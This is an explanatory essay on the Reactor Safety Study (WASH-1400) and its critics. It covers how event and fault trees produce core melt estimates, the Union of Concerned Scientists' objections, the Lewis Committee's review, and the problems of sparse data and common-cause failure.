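# Activist and social-science critiques of reactor probabilistic risk assessment

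## What does a reactor risk assessment calculate, and what did the first one claim?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will fail and how much harm its failures will do. The analyst lists the ways the system can fail, gives each one a probability and a consequence, and combines them into an estimate of risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study's document number is WASH-1400, and it is often called the Rasmussen Report after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC still uses the method his team put together.

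In a power reactor, uranium atoms split inside the core and heat the water around them. Shutting the reactor down stops the splitting, but the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat. If pumps do not carry that heat away, the fuel melts, and Rasmussen's team judged that only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity. By 1975 no American commercial reactor of the types they studied had melted its fuel. Commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without an accident that affected the public. The team could infer from that record only that such accidents should happen less than once in 1,000 reactor-years. To get a more exact estimate, they had to calculate it from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which break often enough to count.

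### From a broken pipe to a core damage frequency

The calculation begins with an initiating event, a mishap that the plant's safety systems must handle. Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two safety systems must then work in turn. The first, injection, pumps stored water into the core. When the stored water runs out, the second, recirculation, collects the spilled water and pumps it back into the core. Suppose also that injection fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it, that recirculation fails 2 times in 100, and that the core melts if either one fails. Real plants have both systems, but the numbers here are invented.

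An event tree is a diagram of what can follow the break. It forks at each safety system into success and failure branches, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path.

| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection works, recirculation works | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.98 | 0.00097 | Intact |
| Injection works, recirculation fails | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.02 | 0.0000198 | Damaged |
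| Injection fails | 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Damaged |

The last path has no fork for recirculation, because without injection the core melts. The frequencies of the two damaging paths add up to 0.0000298, or about one damaged core in 34,000 reactor-years from this kind of break. The analyst then draws a tree for every other initiating event, such as a larger break or a loss of power from the grid, and adds up the frequencies of all the damaging paths. The total is the core damage frequency, which the documents of the 1970s call the probability of core melt.

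Real event trees have more forks. A simplified one in the Reactor Safety Study follows a large pipe break through four systems: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment, which is the sealed building around the reactor. Four forks would make 16 paths, but a loss of power disables everything else, and removing the impossible combinations leaves about half. Across all its trees, the team identified roughly 1,000 sequences that would melt the core.

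The 1-in-100 chance that injection fails comes from a second diagram, the fault tree, which starts from the failure ("no water reaches the core") and works back to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. An injection system might have two pumps that feed a single valve, with either pump able to do the job alone. The water fails to arrive if both pumps fail, the valve sticks, or a maintenance worker has left the line closed. An AND gate joins the two pump failures, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If each pump fails 5 times in 100, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. An OR gate joins that result to the other two causes, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. With 0.0045 for the valve and 0.003 for the maintenance error, the total is 0.01.

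Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If one careless repair could disable both, which is an example of common-cause failure, 0.0025 would be far too low.

A fault tree can stop branching once it reaches parts that have failure records. Nuclear plants had not run long enough to provide most of these records, so Rasmussen's team relied heavily on data from coal and oil power stations and chemical works. The team also conceded that two competent analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system, and that each analyst has to decide which events are too minor to include. The arithmetic is simple and anyone can check it, but the list of events it uses depends on the analyst's skill.

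Even so, the method produced results that its users had not expected. One of the two plants in the study was the Surry station in Virginia, a pressurized water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Engineers had long treated the rupture of a large pipe as the accident to design against. The study calculated that large breaks would lead to a core melt about 3 times in a million reactor-years, while breaks between half an inch and two inches across would do so about 20 times, a third of the plant's total core melt frequency. Small breaks contributed more because they were ten times as frequent and the cooling systems for handling them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

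### From a damaged core to harm

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page divides reactor risk assessment into three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage, which does not measure harm to people outside the plant. For each core damage accident, Level 2 assesses whether the containment would hold and, if not, how much radioactivity would escape. Level 3 estimates how that radioactivity would spread downwind and the injuries, cancers and land contamination it would cause.

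Each level multiplies in further probabilities. In the invented example, if 1 damaged core in 10 also breaks the containment, a large release occurs about once in 340,000 reactor-years. If the wind blows toward the nearest town a tenth of the time, the release reaches the town about once in 3.4 million reactor-years. Assessments arrive at estimates of very rare disasters by multiplying several factors, none of which is especially small.

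The later factors are also less certain. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Level 1 deals with pumps and valves that engineers understand well; Level 2 depends on how violently steam escapes and how the containment responds, and Level 3 on wind and weather. The 1975 study covered all three. To estimate how many people a release would harm, the team ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer. They assumed that people within about 25 miles downwind would evacuate, and based the evacuation speed on records of floods, fires and other emergencies unrelated to reactors.

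### Why the government wanted a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, commissioned the study largely because of an earlier one. In 1957 Congress was considering a law to insure the public against reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The AEC answered with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor much smaller than those of the 1970s lost its coolant and that its safety systems also failed. They estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Time magazine later wrote that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

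WASH-740 had no usable probability to set beside those figures. The experts consulted for it gave estimates ranging from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion for each large reactor, a 10,000-fold difference, according to a passage quoted by the writer Jack Devanney. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, relates that some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could know it.

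A 1965 update raised the worst-case estimate because reactors had grown larger. *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, from the Environment & Society Portal, gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC tried to soften this result by estimating how unlikely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock (2021), describes two attempts. A contractor with little operating data could show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgment, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the results useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

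By 1971 the AEC was under pressure to study reactor accidents again. Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked for the unpublished update to WASH-740, and the AEC turned him down but promised a new study. A federal court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards when assessing plants' environmental effects, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for the AEC's assertion that the worst accidents were too improbable to consider. Wellock shows that the AEC's leaders also hoped for good publicity. Its general manager thought the new report would "bury WASH-740".

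Stephen Hanauer, a technical advisor at the AEC, met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work. He wanted the probabilities but was uneasy about trying to calculate them: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" He had already written that the available techniques could not assure anyone that analysts had thought of every possible failure or had adequate failure data. General Electric had used such techniques to put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense". Rasmussen warned that the final result would lack precision. They went ahead, accepting that they might have to learn by trying. The study required three years, about 70 person-years of work and $4 million, and the NRC took it over when Congress broke up the AEC.

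### The headline numbers

In May 1973, before doing much fault-tree work, Rasmussen told the commissioners that a core melt with serious health effects was about a one-in-a-million event. The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, which Wellock describes as a revelation even to Rasmussen. This counts against the simplest suspicion about the study, that it was written merely to support the answer its sponsor wanted.

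The Executive Summary of the Reactor Safety Study gave a final figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for the chance of a core melt. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study estimated that the probabilities in the summary's charts could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of 4. The main report gave an upper bound for a core melt of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 3,300.

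The team calculated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant. An accident that killed 10 or more people had a probability of 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and one that killed 1,000 or more, 1 in 100 million. The worst accident in the study killed 3,300 people, almost the same toll as in WASH-740, but the team now gave it a probability of one in a billion. Given the study's estimate of how often cores would melt, only about one melt in 50,000 would kill that many people. Most of the study's reassurance therefore depended on how the containment, the weather and the evacuation would limit the harm, which is where a PRA is least certain.

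The summary put the average person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. For large disasters, it gave the following averages for the whole United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
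| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The match with meteorites became the report's best-known claim. The reactor row counts only people who die soon after the accident. The summary reported later cancers separately, estimating that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would add about 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades. The figures for crashes and hurricanes also draw on historical records, while the reactor figures were calculated from the trees. The team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable and that a broader part of society should decide, but it also called the risk "comparatively small" on the first page. In January 1979 the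 NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary.

Critics said that the study and later PRAs conveyed false certainty, left out human and organizational causes, and hid value judgments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group founded in 1969, pressed the charge of false certainty hardest. It called the estimates incomplete and inaccurate, and complained that later plant assessments considered only core damage and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. Sociologists argued that a fault tree can include a valve that someone left shut but not the management, training and commercial pressure that make such mistakes likely. The criticism about values came mainly from philosophers, who argued that analysts take a position on what matters when they choose which deaths to count and which hazards to compare with reactor accidents.

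## What did the Union of Concerned Scientists object to in the 1970s, and was it right?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) was at odds with the AEC before the Reactor Safety Study began, and in 1972 its members were questioning whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and UCS founder, recalled in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television program, that the AEC commissioned the study when those questions arose and badly needed a report that found reactors safe. According to the antinuclear network WISE International, the UCS used the Freedom of Information Act in 1973 to force the release of the unpublished 1965 update of WASH-740.

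UCS then reviewed both the draft and the final version of the study. It argued that Rasmussen's team had understated how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do, and had neglected faults in plant design and construction. It also accused the AEC of steering the study toward a reassuring conclusion.

### The 1974 review of the draft

Kendall wrote the first review with Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. UCS issued it jointly with the Sierra Club, an environmental organization. Kendall and Moglewer put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's estimate, according to Gruss's Harvard Crimson article, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*.

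UCS chairman James MacKenzie blamed the gap on the study's method, which he said had already failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. There is some historical support for this, since Bartel relates that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s, got numbers with major uncertainties, and began to back away from the technique at about the time nuclear engineers took it up. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the review, preferred to blame the analysts, whose "bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise". Their financial interest may explain why UCS distrusted them, but it is not evidence of an error in the calculation.

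UCS and the Sierra Club also accused the AEC of misusing the results. They wrote that whenever the agency summarized the study for the public, the "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished". In an example Bartel gives from the same year, Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. Unlike poker odds, which can be calculated exactly, the study's odds came from sparse data and a good deal of judgment.

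Congress was also about to consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident, and its members would have the study to consult. When they postponed the debate, Daniel Ford of UCS took the delay as a sign that criticism of the study had weakened support for the law.

The Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff also reviewed the draft. They appointed a task force to examine it and sent Rasmussen their comments in December 1974. The NRC published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive work", as quoted in the policy statement that Joseph Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, sent to Congress. The agency said that the team had carefully considered all of the more than 1,800 pages of comments received. However, *Reactor safety study (wash-1400)* (1976), a review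 of the final version, identified several significant areas in which the work was deficient or made unjustified assumptions.

### The 1977 review and the missing pages

In August 1977 UCS published its second review, *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (Kendall, Hubbard and Minor, 1977), which drew on a group of thirteen people and ran to some 200 pages. UCS was more restrained in the preface than in its public statements. It noted that the most ambitious plans would raise the number of American plants from 63 to as many as 1,000 by 2000, and said only that informed technical opinion was divided on whether existing precautions were adequate. A companion volume, Ford's *A history of Federal nuclear safety assesments* (1977), covered the government's earlier studies from WASH-740 onward.

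The second review discussed quality assurance at length, meaning the inspections and audits that check whether a plant matches its design. A fault tree describes the plant as designed. Suppose the drawings show two pumps with power cables in separate trays, but the builder has run both cables through one tray. A single fire can then disable both pumps, a common-cause failure that the drawings seem to rule out. An analyst who leaves out quality assurance assumes that such mistakes are rare or that inspectors catch them.

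UCS also used quality assurance as a case study of how Rasmussen's team handled awkward evidence, drawing on internal AEC documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes the two memoranda at the center of the case, in which E. Gilbert, a member of the study team, set out two ways of dealing with the subject. Under Approach A, the team would look only for data supporting the conclusion that reactor makers, plant owners and the AEC were doing quality assurance adequately. Under Approach B, it would consider the deficiencies that AEC auditors had found. Gilbert recommended Approach B but warned that, because audits record almost nothing except faults, an objective reader might suspect that the full story was much worse.

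UCS also alleged that the team had suppressed a section on quality assurance, which it had drafted but left out of the published study. The environmental group Friends of the Earth, which printed excerpts from the UCS review, made the accusation most strongly. Its *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished By Union of Concerned Scientists* asserted that the documents revealed a study "deliberately skewed to reach a predetermined conclusion", and that AEC and NRC employees made up most of the staff and did the work at the agencies' own headquarters.

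The study team replied that the section was not relevant to the task for which they had developed it. Gilbert instead feared that "professional intervenors", activists who opposed reactor licenses, would use the missing pages to support their worst fears, although he thought the pages showed that the government's inspectors were competent and ought to increase public confidence. He concluded that Rasmussen and Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the study with Rasmussen, had made a tough but correct decision.

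Gilbert's explanation is more damaging than the team's. He called the facts indisputable and defended leaving them out because of what opponents would do with them. But to prove that the result was skewed, UCS needed to show that the missing pages would have changed a probability in the study, and Gilbert does not say that they would have.

### The Lewis Committee

The review that tested these charges began in Congress. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear oversight, held hearings on the study in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to convene a group, including critics, to write a new summary. Marcus Rowden, the NRC's chairman, declined because the Executive Summary expressed the study team's views, and he said a second summary by other people would not change that. He offered an independent review of the critics' comments and of the method. Udall accepted,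 but insisted that the reviewers clearly state the study's accuracy and limits.

The NRC set up the Risk Assessment Review Group, which became known as the Lewis Committee after its chairman, on July 1, 1977. Under its charter, the group was to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess outside reviewers' comments, and advise the NRC on how to use risk assessment in regulation.

| Member | Background |
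|---|---|
| Harold Lewis, chairman | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara; led a 1975 American Physical Society study of reactor safety |
| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory; member of the 1975 study |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory; former head of safety research at the AEC and the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute, the research organization of the electric utilities |
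| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University; member of the 1975 study and a critic of the Reactor Safety Study |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | Physicist at the California Institute of Technology |

The committee had closer ties to the study than its mixed membership suggests. Levine, by then the NRC's director of research, recruited Lewis, and the two redrafted the charter and drew up the list of members. Budnitz became deputy director of Levine's office a month before the committee reported, and stayed on the committee at Lewis's request to finish the work. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group. But people with these ties had little reason to be harsh on the study, so their criticisms of it are more credible than their defense.

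The committee reported in September 1978, after a year of testimony from the NRC, the industry and critics. It called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and judged the method of event trees and fault trees sound. It could not tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions and saw no way to balance them. The study had probably given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident and had often used cautious values where the data were uncertain, which would make the estimate too high. It had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed some accidents, which would make the estimate too low. The committee was certain that the error bands were too narrow.

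The committee severely criticized the quality of the document. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Lewis and colleagues described following references from the main report to one appendix after another in search of the basis for a calculation, without ever quite finding it. Thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared in both the main report and an appendix, and another appendix cited both places with no note that the text was identical. This also made outside review harder. Few outsiders had the resources to check so large a study, many of the qualified people worked for the reactor industry, and those who tried often could not follow the reasoning.

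The committee also found that the team had evaded some good criticism. One company's reviewers had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and reported that 34 remained in the final version. To defend fault trees, the team had presented 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate came within a factor of 4 of the predicted one, but had not mentioned that the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches. The failure rate of such a device depends on a single part whose failure rate is already known, so these successes were weak evidence for predictions about a whole reactor.

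The committee also put some of the blame on outside reviewers. It complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Responsible criticism got lost among the rest, and part of the NRC's staff had adopted an attitude that the committee called, at worst, a "siege mentality".

The committee's harshest findings concerned the Executive Summary. It judged that the summary described the study poorly, did not show the full consequences of accidents or emphasize the uncertainties enough, and that people had misused it in the public debate. The summary addressed the public in a soothing tone, when an executive summary should give a busy official the main findings. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in its charts "early fatalities", since the charts left out later cancers. The team did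 not do so, which the committee called an egregious case. Reviewers had also asked the team to correct the marks showing where the curves for other hazards passed from recorded events to extrapolation, but it did not.

### The ruling on the documents, and two dissents

Ford appeared before the committee and accused the study team of deliberate dishonesty. He said it had avoided collecting information that might show that reactor safety systems were unreliable, or that nobody could tell whether they were reliable. Lewis asked whether he meant that the team had dishonestly closed its mind to available data, and Ford said yes.

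The members interviewed Gilbert and searched the files, finding one further memorandum that appeared to carry out his recommendations. They concluded that the charge of dishonesty was without merit, because Gilbert had recommended the honest approach and the team had rejected the other one. They said the missing section was one of many that the team had left out for various reasons. They also refused to judge the integrity of the whole study by this episode. Even so, they found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered Approach A, and said this deserved "strong disapprobation".

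One weakness in this reasoning is that Gilbert wrote down the conclusion before anyone did the analysis. He described Approach B as a way "to reach a finding" that AEC audits had uncovered all the major deficiencies and that the companies concerned had corrected them, though he said the AEC's records could support this finding. Lewis and colleagues quote Gilbert's sentence without comment. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report, so the ruling against UCS was not unanimous.

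Von Hippel also added a footnote to the committee's endorsement of the method. He accepted that the trees were logical but doubted that analysts could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was "well below the limit set by experience". A record without core melts can establish only that limit, and the calculation was meant to go beyond it.

### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

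The NRC accepted the committee's findings on January 18, 1979. In the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that peer review of the study had been inadequate. They no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. They also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, wherever the data were good enough.

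The commissioners tried to combine these positions in their instructions to the NRC's staff. Staff could use the study to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not make its probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They had to check which past licensing decisions had relied on the study, and could distribute it only with the Lewis Committee's report. Anyone who compared reactor accidents with other hazards had to give the wide range of uncertainty and point out how hard it was to be confident in estimates far below the limit set by experience, a caution von Hippel had given in a footnote.

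Newspapers focused on the NRC's retreat. Bartel quotes a Washington Post headline saying that the NRC had called the 1975 report unreliable. Five days after the NRC's statement, Lewis, Udall, Kendall and John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's reactor division, discussed it on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. Kendall said that the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had been "demolished". UCS wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating reactor, and Kendall believed that some should shut down. Lewis did not think his report justified re-examining them all. He said it had shown that people knew less about reactor safety than they had supposed, not that reactors were less safe than people thought. Taylor answered that the industry had never relied on the 1975 report to make its plants safe. He said it relied on engineering standards and several levels of backup equipment, and had not relaxed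 them after the report appeared.

### How each of the UCS claims stands

UCS objected that **the study's probability of an accident was too low**, but did not establish this. The Lewis Committee examined only the final version of the study, so it never ruled on the factor of 400 that Kendall and Moglewer had applied to the draft. The factor is not credible as a claim about core melts alone. The draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and multiplying that by 400 gives about 1 in 42. At that rate, there would have been about seven core melts in the some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience that Lewis and colleagues counted for the largest reactors, but there had been none. Some of the factor must have come from higher estimates of the harm.

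The industry replied that the study had overstated the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, prepared by the consulting firm Science Applications. The firm concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that the study could not have understated the risk by as much as a factor of 4. Applying these factors to the final core melt figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would give a most likely value of 1 in 240,000 and an upper limit of about 1 in 5,000. The utilities paid for this work, in which the firm claimed to determine whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low overall. The Lewis Committee, which included an EPRI manager, had found that impossible to determine.

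The same report found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13. Its findings broadly matched the committee's, except on the direction of the error and the chance that a reactor fails to shut down when needed. The critics, the official reviewers and the industry's consultants therefore all agreed that Rasmussen's team had claimed too much certainty. Lewis said on television that he thought Rasmussen agreed as well. By then Kendall had moved to the more defensible argument that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he conceded that they might not be.

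UCS argued that the study underestimated the harm an accident would cause. The evidence favors UCS here, though nobody produced a corrected total. Most of the early deaths in the study came from cases in which people did not leave before the radioactive cloud arrived, and the team assumed that this would happen one time in three. The committee thought it quite possible that such a slow evacuation was the average case, which would roughly triple the early deaths. Inhaled radioactivity caused most of the early deaths in the draft but was a minor cause in the final version, because the team had adopted new figures, apparently developed for the study, for the dose from inhaled material and its effects. The committee questioned this change too. As far as it knew, neither of the main expert bodies on radiation protection had reviewed the new dose figures.

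The team made another error in its replies to reviewers who were worried about contaminated groundwater. It wrote that radioactive strontium reaching a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. The committee repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted concentration. But the committee also credited the study with the first systematic calculation of delayed cancers, genetic damage and contaminated land, even though the summary gave these effects little prominence.

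**The study left out design defects and poor quality assurance.** UCS was right about the omission, but nobody knew how much it mattered. Failure records include a defect only if it shows up in ordinary use. A pump or an electrical switch can work for years and still fail in the heat and steam of an accident. Inspectors had recently found safety equipment inside some reactor containments that could not withstand those conditions. They had also found that pumps in Surry's injection and recirculation systems had less water pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer specified. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had a serious fire in 1975, the cables of redundant safety systems ran closer together than the rules allowed. The committee called such defects a fact of life in large, complex systems and could not say how much they added to the probability of a core melt.

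**The method was unreliable.** The Lewis committee rejected the idea that event trees and fault trees are fundamentally flawed, because they only apply logic. But it trusted the resulting probabilities only where the data were adequate, and advised against using them uncritically for public policy. In January 1979 Kendall said that calculating the overall risk was beyond the engineering science of the day, though experience might one day make it possible. His position was close to the committee's. They disagreed mainly about how useful the method was in the meantime, and the committee had the better case, because the study had already exposed a weakness in a check valve, the largest single contributor to core melts in the pressurized water reactor, and plants with that design had dealt with it by 1978.

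In 2015, Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis Committee, judged the study more favorably than the committee had. Bartel reports him as saying that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz had also worked in the NRC's research office, so he was judging the study as a practitioner.

**Officials misused the results.** UCS was clearly right about this. In 1974 it complained about vanishing uncertainties, four years before the committee made a similar criticism its main finding on the Executive Summary. The NRC then disowned the summary. Udall said on television that he had asked for a review partly because supporters of the Price-Anderson Act had used the study to help pass it.

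**The AEC steered the study toward reassurance.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) acknowledges that some AEC officials wanted fault trees to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Udall saw signs that the AEC had commissioned the study in the hope of such an answer, though he thought Rasmussen had done conscientious work. Kendall dropped the charge that Ford had pressed, saying that he thought the study was slanted but not dishonest, and that people sometimes get the result they need without intending to. The documents fit this milder version better than the one Friends of the Earth printed. They show that worry about opponents influenced what the team published, but they contain no sign that anyone altered a probability.

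## Did the assessments claim more certainty than they had?

Lewis and colleagues were sure that the Reactor Safety Study's error band, a factor of 5 in either direction, was too narrow, but said they did not have time to work out a better figure.

An error band can be too narrow for three reasons. There may be too few failure records to estimate the rates used in the trees reliably. Failures that the analyst treats as independent may share a cause. Or the model may leave out something important, such as a whole accident path or the reason a part fails. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the others. More years of operation, for instance, will improve a poor estimate of how often a pump fails, but they will not reveal a missing branch of the tree unless the missing accident begins to happen.

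### Sparse data

Some of the failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study came from only a few data points. The team fitted nearly all its data to a log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, even where the data had some other shape. In some cases every point lay on the same side of the curve. Lewis and colleagues thought this was sloppy but not very harmful, since a bad fit was unlikely to change a rate by more than a factor of two or three.

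They also defended the team's use of expert opinion where it had no data. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet over many races they match the results remarkably well because the people who set them have seen a great many. The committee worried more about events that no engineer had ever seen, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core.

The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and then applied the results to 98 others without widening the error band. One of the two, a boiling water reactor (in which the cooling water boils inside the vessel), had an automatic switch that turned off certain pumps if the reactor failed to shut down. The switch cut the calculated chance of a core melt after such a failure by a factor of 10. Many other reactors lacked the switch in 1975.

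The committee's most telling example came from the Browns Ferry fire. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early in the fire, and the last four failed after five and a half hours, when the tank of compressed air they shared ran out. To estimate how likely those four were to have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster, Rasmussen's team assumed that the valves had the same chance of failing in every minute of the fire and that the average time to failure was five and a half hours. The team calculated a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. By the same reasoning, the committee wrote, a car that has just used up a full tank in 250 miles has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

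More data on valve failures would have improved the estimate of the average failure rate, but the calculation would still have been wrong. The team needed to know why the valves had stopped working and that they all depended on one tank.

### Pumps that fail together

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps but needs only one, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The estimate of how often both fail can change by a factor of a thousand, depending on how many failures the analyst thinks have a shared cause.

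| Assumption | Calculation | Both pumps fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1,000,000 demands |
| Geometric mean of the two extremes | √(0.000001 × 0.001) | 32,000 demands |
| One failure in 10 has a shared cause | (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² | 9,900 demands |
| Every failure has a shared cause | 0.001 | 1,000 demands |

The second row uses a method that the Reactor Safety Study called the square-root bounding model. The analyst multiplies a low estimate by a high one and takes the square root, which gives the midpoint between them in powers of ten. The third row uses a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that would also disable its twin. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and in practice analysts try to estimate the factor from records of parts that failed together.

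The beta factor also implies that adding more identical parts gives a plant little extra protection. A third identical pump lowers the calculated rate of total failure to one in a billion demands if the pumps fail independently, but the rate stays at about one in 10,000 if a tenth of failures disable every pump.

Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticized the square-root method, which takes the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate. Their example was the chance that three neighboring control rods, which slide into the core to shut the reactor down, would all fail to go in. Their arithmetic implies that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. Rasmussen's team got the low estimate, one in a trillion, by assuming that the rods fail independently. They got the high estimate, one in a million, by assuming that when one rod fails, the others fail with it 1 percent of the time.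 The geometric mean is one in a billion.

The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody believed the low estimate, but the method gave it as much influence as the high one. If the low estimate had been a million times lower, the answer would have been a thousand times lower, even with no new evidence about control rods. An ordinary average of the same two estimates gives about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure. The committee would have preferred to give a realistic range instead of a single number.

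Experience suggested a smaller error for the shutdown system as a whole. Operators at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the system out of action during a test. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, from which the committee calculated about 6 failures in 100,000 demands. That was four or five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, roughly at the edge of the study's error band. A single event cannot establish a failure rate, but this one shows that a badly chosen formula does not necessarily make the final result wrong by a factor of hundreds.

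The committee also objected that Rasmussen's team looked for common causes only within the accident sequences it had already selected as likely enough to matter. A better formula would not fix this, because a fire or an earthquake could set off a sequence that the team had discarded because it seemed to need several unrelated failures. The committee therefore thought the best protection against common-cause failures was to prevent or withstand the events that trigger them. It listed eight kinds of event, including fires, earthquakes, floods, explosions and human error.

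Later assessments did find some of these hidden connections. In the late 1980s the NRC reassessed the risk of five plants in a study called NUREG-1150. At the Zion plant in Illinois, the analysts traced 85 percent of the core damage frequency to one chain of events, in which a loss of cooling water makes the seals on the main coolant pumps leak. The plant's owner agreed to fit better seals and make the cooling water supply more reliable. An assessment of Ringhals 1, a Swedish reactor, found that some electrical protection circuits served both safety equipment and ordinary equipment. Engineers had not formally classed such auxiliary systems as safety equipment, so rules focused on safety equipment could easily have missed them.

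### What the tree leaves out

Analysts have no master list of accidents to check a tree's branches against. Lewis and colleagues concluded that it was "conceptually impossible" for the trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. A real plant may have billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome. Some events also fit poorly into a diagram that allows only success or failure, since a valve can leak and a fire can be of any size. Analysts can at most show, with reasonable assurance, that what they have left out adds little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues counted an omission as significant if it would at least double that total.

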